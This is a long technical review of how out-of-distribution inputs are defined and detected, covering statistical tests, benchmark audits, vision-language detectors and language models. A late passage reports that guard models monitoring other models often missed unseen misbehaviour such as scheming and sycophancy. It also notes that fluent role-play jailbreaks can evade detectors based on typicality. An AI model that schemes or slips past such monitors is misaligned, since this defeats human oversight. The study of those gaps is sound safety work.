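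| Assumption about P and Q | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if P's support has a known maximum width |
| Supports do not overlap, and the density of P or Q is smooth to a known degree | Possible | Possible if P's support has a known maximum width |
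| Supports do not overlap, and P's support is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| Supports do not overlap, P's support is convex, and P has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The learner for the second row accepts every input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an input from Q, because none can be that close, and it accepts more of P as the examples accumulate. Some finite number of examples is enough for any given P, but no single number is enough for every P. If P consists of 1,000 equally likely, tight, widely separated clumps, the learner still rejects 1 percent of P on average after about 4,600 examples. With a million clumps, reaching the same rate takes about 4.6 million examples.

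The impossibility in the first row arises because a finite sample cannot rule out a very narrow gap. Suppose an algorithm receives examples spread evenly between 0 and 1. It eventually has to stop and accept nearly the whole interval, or it would flag too much of P. But P might have a tiny gap that the examples don't reveal, and Q might always produce the number in the middle of that gap.

Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar construction to disprove a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. They also show that if a share α of the inputs comes from Q, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for all pairs with disjoint supports. If α is 10 percent, that limit is 9 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent error rate from accepting every input.

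Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have favorable properties like those in the table. That is plausible, but the engineer has to know τ or the degree of smoothness in advance, and both depend on how one measures the inputs. For example, a photograph of a wolf may be closer in pixel values to some of the training photographs than a photograph of a cat at night is.

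### Testing several inputs together

The jammed machine is much easier to detect after it has printed twice. A technician who flags two equal numbers in a row has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a power of 100 percent against a jam at any number, without having to suspect 7 in advance.

A test's power to detect a small difference grows with batch size. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution and Q is the same distribution shifted to a mean of 0.3. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a two-sided test of the average detects the difference 6 percent of the time with one input, 32 percent with 25 inputs and 85 percent with 100.

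*A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) proves a more general result for a test based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Under the paper's conditions, the test's power approaches 1 as the number of OOD inputs, m, increases, even if Q also moves closer to P, as long as it does so slowly enough. But if the distance shrinks faster than 1/√m, no test can have high power.

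At any fixed batch size, some alternatives are too close to P to detect, so anyone guaranteeing a certain power has to state which alternatives the guarantee covers. *Integral-Operator-Based Spectral Algorithms for Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2025) formalizes this as a "detection boundary", the smallest separation from P at which a test with n samples can limit its misses over a stated class of alternatives.

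Even a large difference between distributions can be hard to detect if there are very many possible inputs. Suppose P is uniform over a trillion images, and Q is uniform over a randomly selected half of them. The chance that a batch of 1,000 images contains a repeat is about one in two million under P and one in a million under Q, so the batch will almost certainly contain none. If nobody knows which half Q covers, such a batch is practically no evidence about which distribution produced it.

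Batch tests also don't settle how to handle a single input, which *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) calls the hardest case. A pet door has to open or stay shut for each animal, but one airplane among 99 ordinary pet photographs may have little effect on a test of the whole batch.

SITN works on a single image by testing the numbers from that image as a batch, but it can detect only departures that appear across those numbers, such as a repeated pattern. It would not detect a source that always outputs the same ordinary photograph of a cat because, as with the printing machine, an observer would need to see the photograph twice.

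### A test that covers all computable tests

One could try to combine all the tests instead of choosing a single one. *Universality, optimality, and randomness deficiency* (2014) credits the mathematician Per Martin-Löf with proving that there are "universal" tests, which cover every test in a very broad class of algorithms.

A Martin-Löf test assigns each string of bits a level, and the strings at level m or higher can have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ. A level of 10 is therefore comparable to a p-value of about 1 in 1,000. *Randomness* gives the example of a test that looks only at the odd-numbered bits and counts the 1s before the first 0. The string 11111 has level 3 and 11011 has level 1. Half of all random strings reach level 1, a quarter reach level 2, and so on.

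A universal test δ₀ satisfies the following inequality for every other test δ and every string x:

$$\delta_0(x)\ge\delta(x)-c$$

The constant c can depend on δ but not on x. *Randomness* also gives an explicit universal test for the uniform distribution over strings of n bits:

$$\delta_0(x)=n-C(x\mid n)-1$$

Here C(x|n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given n. A string of 1,000 ones has a very short program, so its level is close to 1,000. A string produced by 1,000 coin flips usually has no program much shorter than itself, so its level is near 0.

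The limit on false alarms comes from counting programs. A string reaches level m only if some program of at most n − m − 1 bits produces it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ such programs, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ of the 2ⁿ strings can reach that level.

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) applies the idea to other distributions with the randomness deficiency

$$\delta(x)=-\log P(x)-K(x\mid P^*)$$

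where K is a version of Kolmogorov complexity and P* is a shortest description of P. This score can be high even where P has its highest probability. The paper gives the example of 0 under a finely divided Gaussian centered at 0. It is the most probable value, but it still counts as anomalous because its description is much shorter than its probability would suggest. For the same reason, the score should flag the uniformly gray image that a density threshold accepts.

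No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. A compressor that shortens a string substantially shows that the string has a short description, but one may still exist if the compressor fails. For example, ordinary compressors cannot shorten a million binary digits of π by much, although a short program can generate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (2024) describes an earlier method that replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a universal source coder, a general-purpose compressor, and adapts the principle to batches of continuous data.

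*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that a string that passes a universal test passes every other test "neglecting a change in significance level", but the constant c can make that change very large. If c is 20 bits, an input with a p-value of one in a billion under a specialized test is guaranteed only the equivalent of about one in a thousand under the universal test. A single number from the printing machine can provide at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of evidence, and c can easily exceed that.

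An image with 3,072 values of 8 bits each has 24,576 bits, so a constant of a few hundred bits would often be tolerable. But suppose P is uniform over all such images and Q always outputs one particular image that looks like noise and has no short description. A specialized test that contained a copy of the image would flag it, but the copy would take up about 24,576 bits. The constant for that test can therefore be as large as the evidence, and the universal test would accept the image.

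This happens because the universal test favors some alternatives as well. The randomness deficiency is the logarithm of

$$\frac{2^{-K(x\mid P^*)}}{P(x)}$$

which makes it the same kind of comparison as a density ratio, with a background that gives more weight to inputs with short descriptions. The test therefore has most power against sources whose outputs are simpler than their probabilities under P would suggest. Many faults may be like that, such as a camera that sends only black images. But a photograph of a wolf probably takes about as many bits to describe as a photograph of a husky.

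### Choosing alternatives without choosing a task

All of these methods assume something about the unwanted inputs, for example that they lie at least a distance τ from P, have short descriptions, or arrive in batches from one source. None of these assumptions involves labels or a purpose. Garov and Chaudhuri leave class labels out of their main analysis but still need to restrict the possible alternatives. The need to choose alternatives is therefore not evidence that OOD depends on a task.

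The owner of the pet photographs could base the alternatives on the camera's repair records, which might list misted lenses, failed sensors and loose mounts. The owner could then use the same detector for every model trained on the photographs. This assumes that bad images come from the recorded faults, which is a factual claim that the owner could find to be wrong, for example if rain had blurred most of the bad images.

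A purpose becomes relevant when the engineer has to divide up the false alarms. Suppose again that P is the standard normal distribution, and that the engineer expects equal numbers of unwanted inputs from the distribution centered at 3 and the narrow one. An engineer who wants to catch as many of them as possible would choose the last of the four rules in the table, which catches about 51 percent on average. If inputs from the narrow distribution do no harm in a particular system, the first rule is better. If they do ten times as much harm as inputs from the other distribution, the third rule is better. The engineer expects the same inputs in all three cases, and the same inputs are OOD by origin, so the cases differ only in how much harm the missed inputs do.

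The inputs an engineer should expect also depend on where the system operates. A wolf will rarely approach the pet door in a suburb, while a website where people upload pictures will receive many cartoons. P does not contain these facts about the deployment. They don't depend on the label set either, since the website would receive the same cartoons whether its classifier identified species or breeds.

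This independence from the task is harder to maintain when the unwanted inputs closely resemble ordinary ones. An engineer can use repair records and assumptions about distance to describe a misted lens or a failed sensor, but they give no reason to look for a wolf among photographs of huskies. To catch wolves, the engineer has to decide that the difference between wolves and dogs matters, or use features from someone who has already decided that.

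## How much human judgement decides

Before anyone can test a detector, people decide that wolves matter, choose the reference data, name the classes and label the test images. Some judgements create the fact they state, as when a council sets a speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour. Others only report a fact and can be wrong. A police officer who says a car was doing 62 may have misread the radar gun. If every judgement behind "OOD" were like the council's, an input would be OOD whenever people said so. If they were all like the officer's, people could be wrong about which inputs are OOD, and someone could correct them.

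### Choosing the reference data

The owner of the 50,000 daylight photographs chooses them as the standard. After that, the owner's opinion counts no more than anyone else's on whether a new picture came from the same source.

A test that was correctly judged to be OOD can go out of date when training data changes. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark for vision networks trained on images from across the web. It notes that earlier collections of shifted images, including the sculptures and paintings of ImageNet-R, were designed to differ from ImageNet. A network trained on web images has probably seen many paintings, so the same test can be OOD for an ImageNet classifier but not for the newer network.

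People can also use the same dataset and mean different things by it. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched for OOD images in ImageNet's own validation set, the 50,000 images that most large benchmarks use as their in-distribution examples. They found 655 that show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The barb image is in-distribution by origin but OOD by label. Whether it belongs to "ImageNet" depends on whether the name refers to the images the collectors gathered or to the classes they meant to gather.

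These images are hard to detect. With the best of 21 detectors and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the most accurate supervised network in the study flagged 35 percent of them, compared with 83 percent of the images in NINCO, a set of new classes from other sources. The images were likely to be difficult because human checkers had already passed all 655 as known classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label. But the result also fits Rozumnyi and colleagues' suspicion that, on the usual test sets, detectors may exploit differences in how people collected the images.

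### What happens when two people agree

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, asked people to label 125,436 photographs from Flickr. For each photograph, labelers saw the ten classes that an ImageNet classifier ranked most likely, with the most similar ImageNet picture from each. They marked whether the photograph belonged to any of the ten classes, or chose "Difficult". At least two people labeled each photograph independently, and the researchers kept only those that the labelers agreed were OOD. This left 17,632 images, about one in seven, which they named OpenImage-O.

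Although they agreed, both labelers could have been wrong to call these images OOD, because they saw only the classifier's top ten guesses and the correct class might have been the eleventh. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked for such mistakes in the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. They drew 400 random images from each set and checked them for any object from the thousand classes.

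| Test set | Images that contain an ImageNet object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| COOD | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

The two-person rule worked fairly well, but choosing images by their class names often worked badly. Some of the errors are categorical, meaning that the "new" class was really an old one, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others are incidental, as when a picture in the class "sky" contains an airplane, or a picture of a table knife also shows a plate.

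Errors on this scale change what a test measures. If a detector flagged every Places image without ImageNet objects and 5 percent of the rest, its measured power would be only about 43 percent. The errors also favor weaker networks. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognized the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted its confidence as a mistake. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success.

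In earlier work, Long and colleagues' linear rule separated SSB-hard from ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.968, against 0.772 for the best ordinary detector. If 41.6 percent of SSB-hard images contain known objects, as the audit found, a detector that treats those images like any others with known objects can't have an AUROC above about 0.79. The best ordinary detector came close to that limit. The linear rule exceeded it, so it must have used some other difference between the two collections, and its score is weaker evidence about new classes than it seemed.

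In this work, people mostly use judgement to report what a picture contains. Anyone can see the oranges in the photograph of the flying fox, and the auditors left at most 6.7 percent of any sample undecided. But they had first adopted a rule that a picture is in-distribution if it contains any known object. Under a rule that considers only the main subject, the same photograph would be out-of-distribution (OOD). People have to choose between these rules, because the photograph doesn't determine which one to use.

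Judgements are less reliable on the hard cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier team of experts had been unable to assign to any class. Their annotators could consult a language model's description, a reverse image search and a list of easily confused classes. Two of them judged each image separately, and a third joined them to discuss disagreements. The earlier team had judged 474 of the images to be outside ImageNet. The new team agreed on 205 of these, found an object from an ImageNet class in 197, and could not decide on 72. Of all 2,597 images, 980 remained ambiguous.

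Only about 2 percent of the images in the validation set are undecided, but they are concentrated near the boundaries between classes, where a detector most needs testing. When the new team overruled the old one, it used evidence to correct the earlier judgement, for example by tracing a picture to a page that named the species.

Guerin et al. object to the two-person method for other reasons: images that are difficult for people need not be difficult for a network, and the method doesn't cover images that are less clearly OOD. The second point is right, since the consensus rule removes those images. The first doesn't matter here, because Wang and colleagues asked the labelers only what the photograph showed, not whether the network would get it wrong.

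### Naming the classes

Mucsányi and colleagues define a task both as the true function from inputs to outputs and as the factor of variation that matters to us, and they say the two definitions explain the same concept. Both apply when someone names a class. People choose the factor, but after that they usually can't choose the correct output for a given input.

ImageNet's makers could have used "seal" instead of "sea lion" without making a factual error. Given their choice, the northern elephant seal is OOD because it lacks a sea lion's external ears, a fact Bitterwolf and colleagues looked up. The Sumatran orangutan was harder. ImageNet's class lists "orangutan" and "orang", which include the Sumatran species, and the Latin name *Pongo pygmaeus*, which covers only the Bornean one. Further study of orangutans would not settle which name the class follows. Bitterwolf and colleagues ruled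 that a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan cannot count as OOD. They reasoned, sensibly, that a detector should not be penalised when any of the class's names fits, but by ruling this way they completed the definition of the class.

Names can also determine what a detector can find. Vision-language models compare an image with words, so a detector built on one can flag an image that fits some other name better than any of the thousand class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on their 655 images with eight such models. The table gives the average power at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

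| Names available to the detector | Power (%) |
|---|---|
| The thousand ImageNet classes | 22.2 |
| Those and 5,000 entries from a general dictionary | 25.4 |
| Those and about 19,600 close relatives of the classes, listed by a language model | 41.4 |
| Those and the 522 correct names | 86.2 |

The last row is a limit, because nobody has the correct names in advance. It shows that the models already represented most of the relevant differences, and that the detectors missed them because they lacked the names, since supplying the name "barb" did not change the barb itself.

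### Two kinds of similarity

A person who calls a night photograph of a cat "different" may be talking about how it looks or what it shows. Mukhoti uses this distinction to classify OOD data. "Shifted" images, which would include the night photograph, look different from the training data but show the same things. "Near OOD" images look similar but show something else, and "far OOD" images differ in both ways.

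To generate images of the first two types, Mukhoti needs a number for each kind of similarity. For appearance, the paper uses LPIPS, which compares how two images activate the layers of a trained network, because this measure agrees well with human judgements of likeness. For meaning, it uses an ensemble of T classifiers and calculates how much they disagree:

$$I(x)=H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x)\Big]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big[p_t(y\mid x)\big]$$

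Here H is entropy, and p_t(y|x) is the distribution over labels from classifier t. If one classifier assigns an image probability 1 of showing a cat and another assigns it probability 1 of showing a dog, their average is split evenly between the two labels and I is log 2, or about 0.69. If both classifiers split their probability evenly between cat and dog, I is 0.

The second measure is weaker. If every classifier in the ensemble is sure that the airplane is a dog, I is also 0, and the airplane counts as similar in meaning to the training data. Mukhoti also has to choose cut-offs, and keeps images with I between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The lower limits come from comparing scores with those of validation images, and the upper limits are 0.4 higher.

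An experiment can measure how alike two pictures look to people, and what the pictures depict is usually not in doubt. But these facts don't determine which kind of similarity should decide whether an input is OOD.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure distance from a reference by how hard people find the images. Humans have no fixed training set, so the researchers took undistorted photographs as the reference. They used existing data in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, with 65 combinations of distortion type and strength and four people for each. The score of a combination is

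$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{l}_d-\bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where the two averages are of people's accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, after a logit transformation (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. If average accuracy corresponds to 95 percent on clear pictures and 80 percent on blurred ones, and s_u is 0.5, the score is about −3.1. A blur and a loss of contrast with the same score are equally hard for people, even though no setting of the two distortions is comparable in itself.

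The scores fell into four groups, which the researchers labeled reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance. People tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and almost no network matched their errors as closely. Convolutional networks, which recognize images by combining small local patterns, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on near-OOD pictures but less human-like errors on far-OOD ones. Models trained on images and text were among the most human-like in both groups.

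The score measures how people perform, and a particular network may fail on other pictures, which supports Guerin et al.'s point about difficulty. But people do seem to agree about what is difficult. In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), people compared pairs drawn from 900 generated images, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.871 with the intended difficulty levels.

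### Almost every new image lies outside the training data

Geometry seems to offer a way to define "unlike the training data" without human judgement. The convex hull of the training data contains every weighted average of the training points. With one measurement, such as an animal's weight, the hull is the range from the lightest animal to the heaviest. One could call predictions inside the hull interpolation and those outside it extrapolation, and flag the inputs that require extrapolation.

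Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions nearly every new point falls outside. They cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 0 when

$$N<\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 1 when N is larger. For d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image it is about 10⁴⁵⁹.

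The reason is that a point has to be within range in every direction at once. Suppose an image consisted of 3,072 independent, continuous measurements. With 50,000 training images, a new image would have only a 0.004 percent chance of falling outside the training range on any given measurement, but a 12 percent chance of doing so on at least one. To be inside the hull, the image must also be within range for every weighted combination of the measurements, of which there are infinitely many. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made the same point by observing that in high dimensions most of the volume lies near the boundary. A shell covering the outermost 1 percent of a ball's radius contains 3 percent of the ball's volume in three dimensions and 63 percent in a hundred.

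Real images are neither uniform nor independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked image datasets. They selected 10, 20 or 30 image features at random and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

| Data and features | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
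| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| MNIST, trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even if images vary in only a few ways, the number of samples needed for their convex hull to contain a new point can still grow exponentially with dimension. Balestriero and colleagues found this growth in artificial data on a single curve that bends through many dimensions, because the number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) adds theoretical support, finding that the sample has to grow at least exponentially for several families of distributions. When there are more dimensions than samples, the hull is flat and a new point almost never lies in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*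 (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless in that case.

A detector that flagged everything outside the hull would have a false-alarm rate near 100 percent, because even new photographs of ordinary cats nearly always fall outside it. The average of all 50,000 pet photographs lies inside the hull by definition, although it is a brownish blur that shows no animal. Balestriero and colleagues infer that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a network will generalize, since networks do well on test images that are nearly all outside the hull. The hull is therefore a poor measure of likeness, but this result doesn't settle whether there is a better measure that people don't have to choose.

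### The ugly duckling

An older argument denies that similarity can be defined without judging which properties matter. The theoretical physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if every property counts equally, any two distinct things are as similar as any other two. He named the result after Andersen's ugly duckling because it implies that the duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

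If we describe each picture by two features, whether it shows a cat or an airplane and whether it shows day or night, there are four kinds of picture. In the broadest sense, a property is any set of these kinds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. A daytime cat and a nighttime cat share four of them, namely "cat", "cat or day", "cat or night", and the property that all pictures have. A daytime cat and a nighttime airplane also share four, namely "cat by day or airplane by night", "cat or night", "airplane or day", and the property that all pictures have. With N kinds, any two different kinds share 2ᴺ⁻² properties.

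If the training data contain only daytime cats, the other three kinds of picture (cats at night, airplanes by day and airplanes at night) are therefore all equally unlike them. The property "cat by day or airplane by night" takes a long phrase to describe only because the description started from cats and daylight, so the length doesn't show that the property is more contrived than "cat". If someone called that property "matched" and started from "cat" and "matched", they would need a long phrase for daylight, "matched cat or unmatched airplane". The two starting points give different answers about which pictures resemble a daytime cat.

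| Compared with a daytime cat | Shared, of all 16 properties | Shared, of cat/airplane and day/night | Shared, of cat/airplane and matched/unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nighttime cat | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Daytime airplane | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Nighttime airplane | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing which properties to compare involves the same kind of judgement as choosing coordinates for measurements. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar tells us little until someone specifies in what respect. His example was luggage at an airport. A bystander notices its shape and color, the pilot cares about its weight, and a passenger cares about its destination and owner, so they would group the same bags differently.

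Goodman's earlier puzzle about induction is even closer to the problem of shifted data. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Similarly, a set of daytime cats fits both "cat" and "matched", and the two predictions differ only at night.

### Features that the data support

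Watanabe's theorem depends on giving all properties equal weight, and a defender of objective similarity can reject that premise. Whiskers, pointed ears and fur tend to occur together, so someone who knows that a picture shows a cat can predict much more about it than someone who knows only that it is "matched". On this view, the data give us reason to weight some features more than others, and we can find out which by checking how well they predict new cases.

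In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues examined over 700 tests that researchers would ordinarily call OOD. For each test, they trained models without one group of materials, such as all those containing magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry, then had the models predict the formation energies of that group. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

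Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85 percent of the elements. A much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68 percent. The serious failures mostly involved nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues distinguish "statistically" OOD data, in which some attribute has a different distribution, from "representationally" OOD data, which lie outside the region that the training data cover in the model's representation. They projected each model's representation onto two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data at every test point. About three quarters (76 percent) of the structures with magnesium lay in well-covered regions, but 87 percent of those with oxygen lay outside them.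 R² was close to 0 for the oxygen structures outside these regions and above 0.9 for the rest. In another test, models trained on simpler structures made predictions for structures with five or more elements. Earlier work had described success on this test as an emergent ability of large networks, but 92 percent of the test structures were in covered regions.

Errors on the structures with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but errors for hydrogen became about five times larger when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures. The intuition that magnesium compounds must be unlike everything else is therefore an empirical claim, and it was mostly false in this case.

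The boundary between covered and uncovered regions still depends partly on human choices. Li and colleagues set the density threshold at 0.001, and the method they used to flatten the data has adjustable settings. Flattened data can also give a false picture of what is covered. When Balestriero and colleagues applied eight other flattening methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, many corners appeared to be surrounded, even though each lies outside the hull of all the others. Errors tended to be larger where density was low, but density was an imperfect guide to the error for individual materials.

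The stronger evidence comes from how models represent elements. The graph network and the tree models represent atoms by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which places magnesium among elements in the training data. A language model that read descriptions of the crystals treated each element's name as a separate token. It did well on ordinary test data but was the worst model on most of the tests with an element left out of training, possibly because nothing in its input indicated that magnesium resembles calcium. Both representations identify magnesium correctly, but the one based on attributes is better for predicting energies, and human judgement did not decide that.

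Even with a dataset of only about 1,200 structures made from the six elements from chromium to copper, the tree model predicted structures containing an element missing from its training data with an R² of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 on ordinary test data. Chemists used attributes like electronegativity for many purposes long before these models existed, which suggests that the support for these attributes is not specific to one task.

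But features were always judged by how well they predicted something, here the formation energy. For a buyer who wants to know which materials contain no imported elements, the name of the element is the right feature and electronegativity is useless. Data showing that a feature predicts energy well doesn't show that it is the right feature for the buyer's question.

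## Models whose task is set by the user

A chemist who wants to predict energies and a buyer who wants to avoid imported elements can use the same general-purpose model. Its developers fixed no task in advance, so the label view cannot be applied until a user supplies a label set. The distribution view is also hard to apply, because the training data are vast and often undisclosed. Lu and colleagues treat large pretrained models separately in their survey, partly because the definition of OOD for these models is still changing.

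### Class names typed at run time

The CLIP network has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned images taught the encoders to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP as both a classifier and a detector without training it further.

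The user types K class names. A program puts each name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector. The program then calculates the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image's vector and the vector for each name, and scores the image by

$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much small differences count, and Ming and colleagues usually set it to 1. The detector flags an image whose score falls below a threshold. Otherwise, the classifier gives the image the most similar name.

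Suppose a user types "cat" and "dog". A night photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.27 and 0.20 to the two names, so it scores 0.517. An airplane has similarities of 0.17 and 0.16 and scores 0.502, so a threshold of 0.51 flags it as out-of-distribution. If the user types "airplane" and "ship" instead, the airplane might have similarities of 0.28 and 0.21 and the cat 0.16 and 0.15. The same threshold would then flag the cat and not the airplane, even though the network and the image vectors haven't changed.

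An image can score low because more than one name fits, as with the ImageNet photographs that show several objects. A picture of a cat beside a dog might score 0.5, the lowest possible value with two names.

Ming and colleagues define OOD by the named classes and explicitly not by CLIP's training data. In their tests, wolves are OOD for a set of ten ImageNet classes that includes dogs, but in-distribution for another set of 20 classes. The next table gives power at a 5 percent false-alarm rate for several sets of names, averaged over four collections of OOD images.

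| Names typed | AUROC | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 0.987 | 92.9 |
| Pet breeds | 0.996 | 98.3 |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.998 | 99.7 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 0.993 | 97.4 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 0.945 | 67.4 |

It is harder to name everything the user does not want. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tried adding "the opposite of" to each class name to describe the other images. The AUROC was 0.719 with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.614 with the roles exchanged.

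Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that traditional definitions cannot describe OOD detection with CLIP, because what is OOD has nothing to do with CLIP's training data or its ability to generalize. This seems true of definitions based on the training distribution. But the earlier survey by Yang and colleagues also counted inputs to which a model is not meant to generalize, which would include airplanes when a user types only "cat" and "dog".

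Users can also supply images instead of names. *ClusterMine* (2025) uses in-distribution images to select names from a large text corpus. This saves the user from typing a list, but the choice of names depends on the corpus and on the associations CLIP has learned.

*OODBench* rejects lists of categories altogether for models with an open vocabulary. It pairs images with the names of objects in them and counts a pair as OOD if the object is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such pairs, the researchers look for weak matches between image and name, using scores that approximate the pointwise mutual information:

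$$\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}$$

Here x is the image and c the name. The density p(x) cancels, so the quantity does not measure how rare the image is. A street scene with a small bottle in the gutter could be in-distribution when paired with "car" and OOD when paired with "bottle". Whether the image is OOD therefore depends on what the user asks about it, even without a list of classes.

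### What stands in for a training distribution

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) judge in *Safeguarding Large Language Models* that defining OOD instances for these models is "generally very difficult, if not impossible". The training corpora are so large that it is hard to say what they leave out, and the models write free text instead of choosing from a few classes. Dong and colleagues consider a definition more feasible in a specific application, where OOD can mean irrelevant to the main task or very different from normal inputs.

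Treating each word as a label does little to save the label view for language models. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing a token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary can spell out practically any text, so hardly any correct answer lies outside it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of token as classification so that they can reuse OOD detectors, but they use the detectors to find wrong answers, which is the goal of the error view.

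Suppose the company that makes the pet door puts a language model on its website to answer customers' questions. Three kinds of message might count as OOD in practice:

- A request for a wedding poem is out of scope, although the model has probably read thousands of them.
- "What color is the door I bought last year?" is unanswerable without the customer's records, although the wording is ordinary and the subject is right.
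- A question in Faroese about resetting the door is in scope and answerable, but unlike the English examples on which the company fine-tuned the model.

A detector for one kind may miss the other two. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) addresses the first kind by using a small additional model to track how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the second. It says that an agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering) should detect when a request or situation is beyond its capability.

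Many experiments use the third kind. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats one set of school science questions as in-distribution, another set of science questions as a small shift, and questions about law or medicine as a large one. A large language model has very likely been trained on much legal and medical text, so the law and medicine questions are OOD only relative to the first set.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares the likelihood of a text x before and after fine-tuning:

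$$\log p_{tuned}(x)-\log p_{pre}(x)$$

The detector's score is a density ratio with the pretrained model as the background. If fine-tuning leaves the likelihoods of a common sentence and a string of gibberish unchanged, both score 0, so the detector does not measure how familiar a text was to the pretrained model.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests guard models, which read conversations and judge whether another model behaved safely. Seven test sets contain kinds of misbehavior that are absent from the guards' training set, including scheming and extreme sycophancy. These conversations are OOD with respect to that training set but, as the paper notes, not with respect to the guards' pretraining data. The guards still often caught only a small share of the unsafe conversations, so broad pretraining had not made up for the gaps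 in the narrower training set.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) instead says that jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) are OOD by definition because they must deviate from natural language. I doubt that they must, since a role-playing jailbreak can be written in fluent English. A harmless message from a customer in a hurry may also be full of mistakes.

### Different stages, different references

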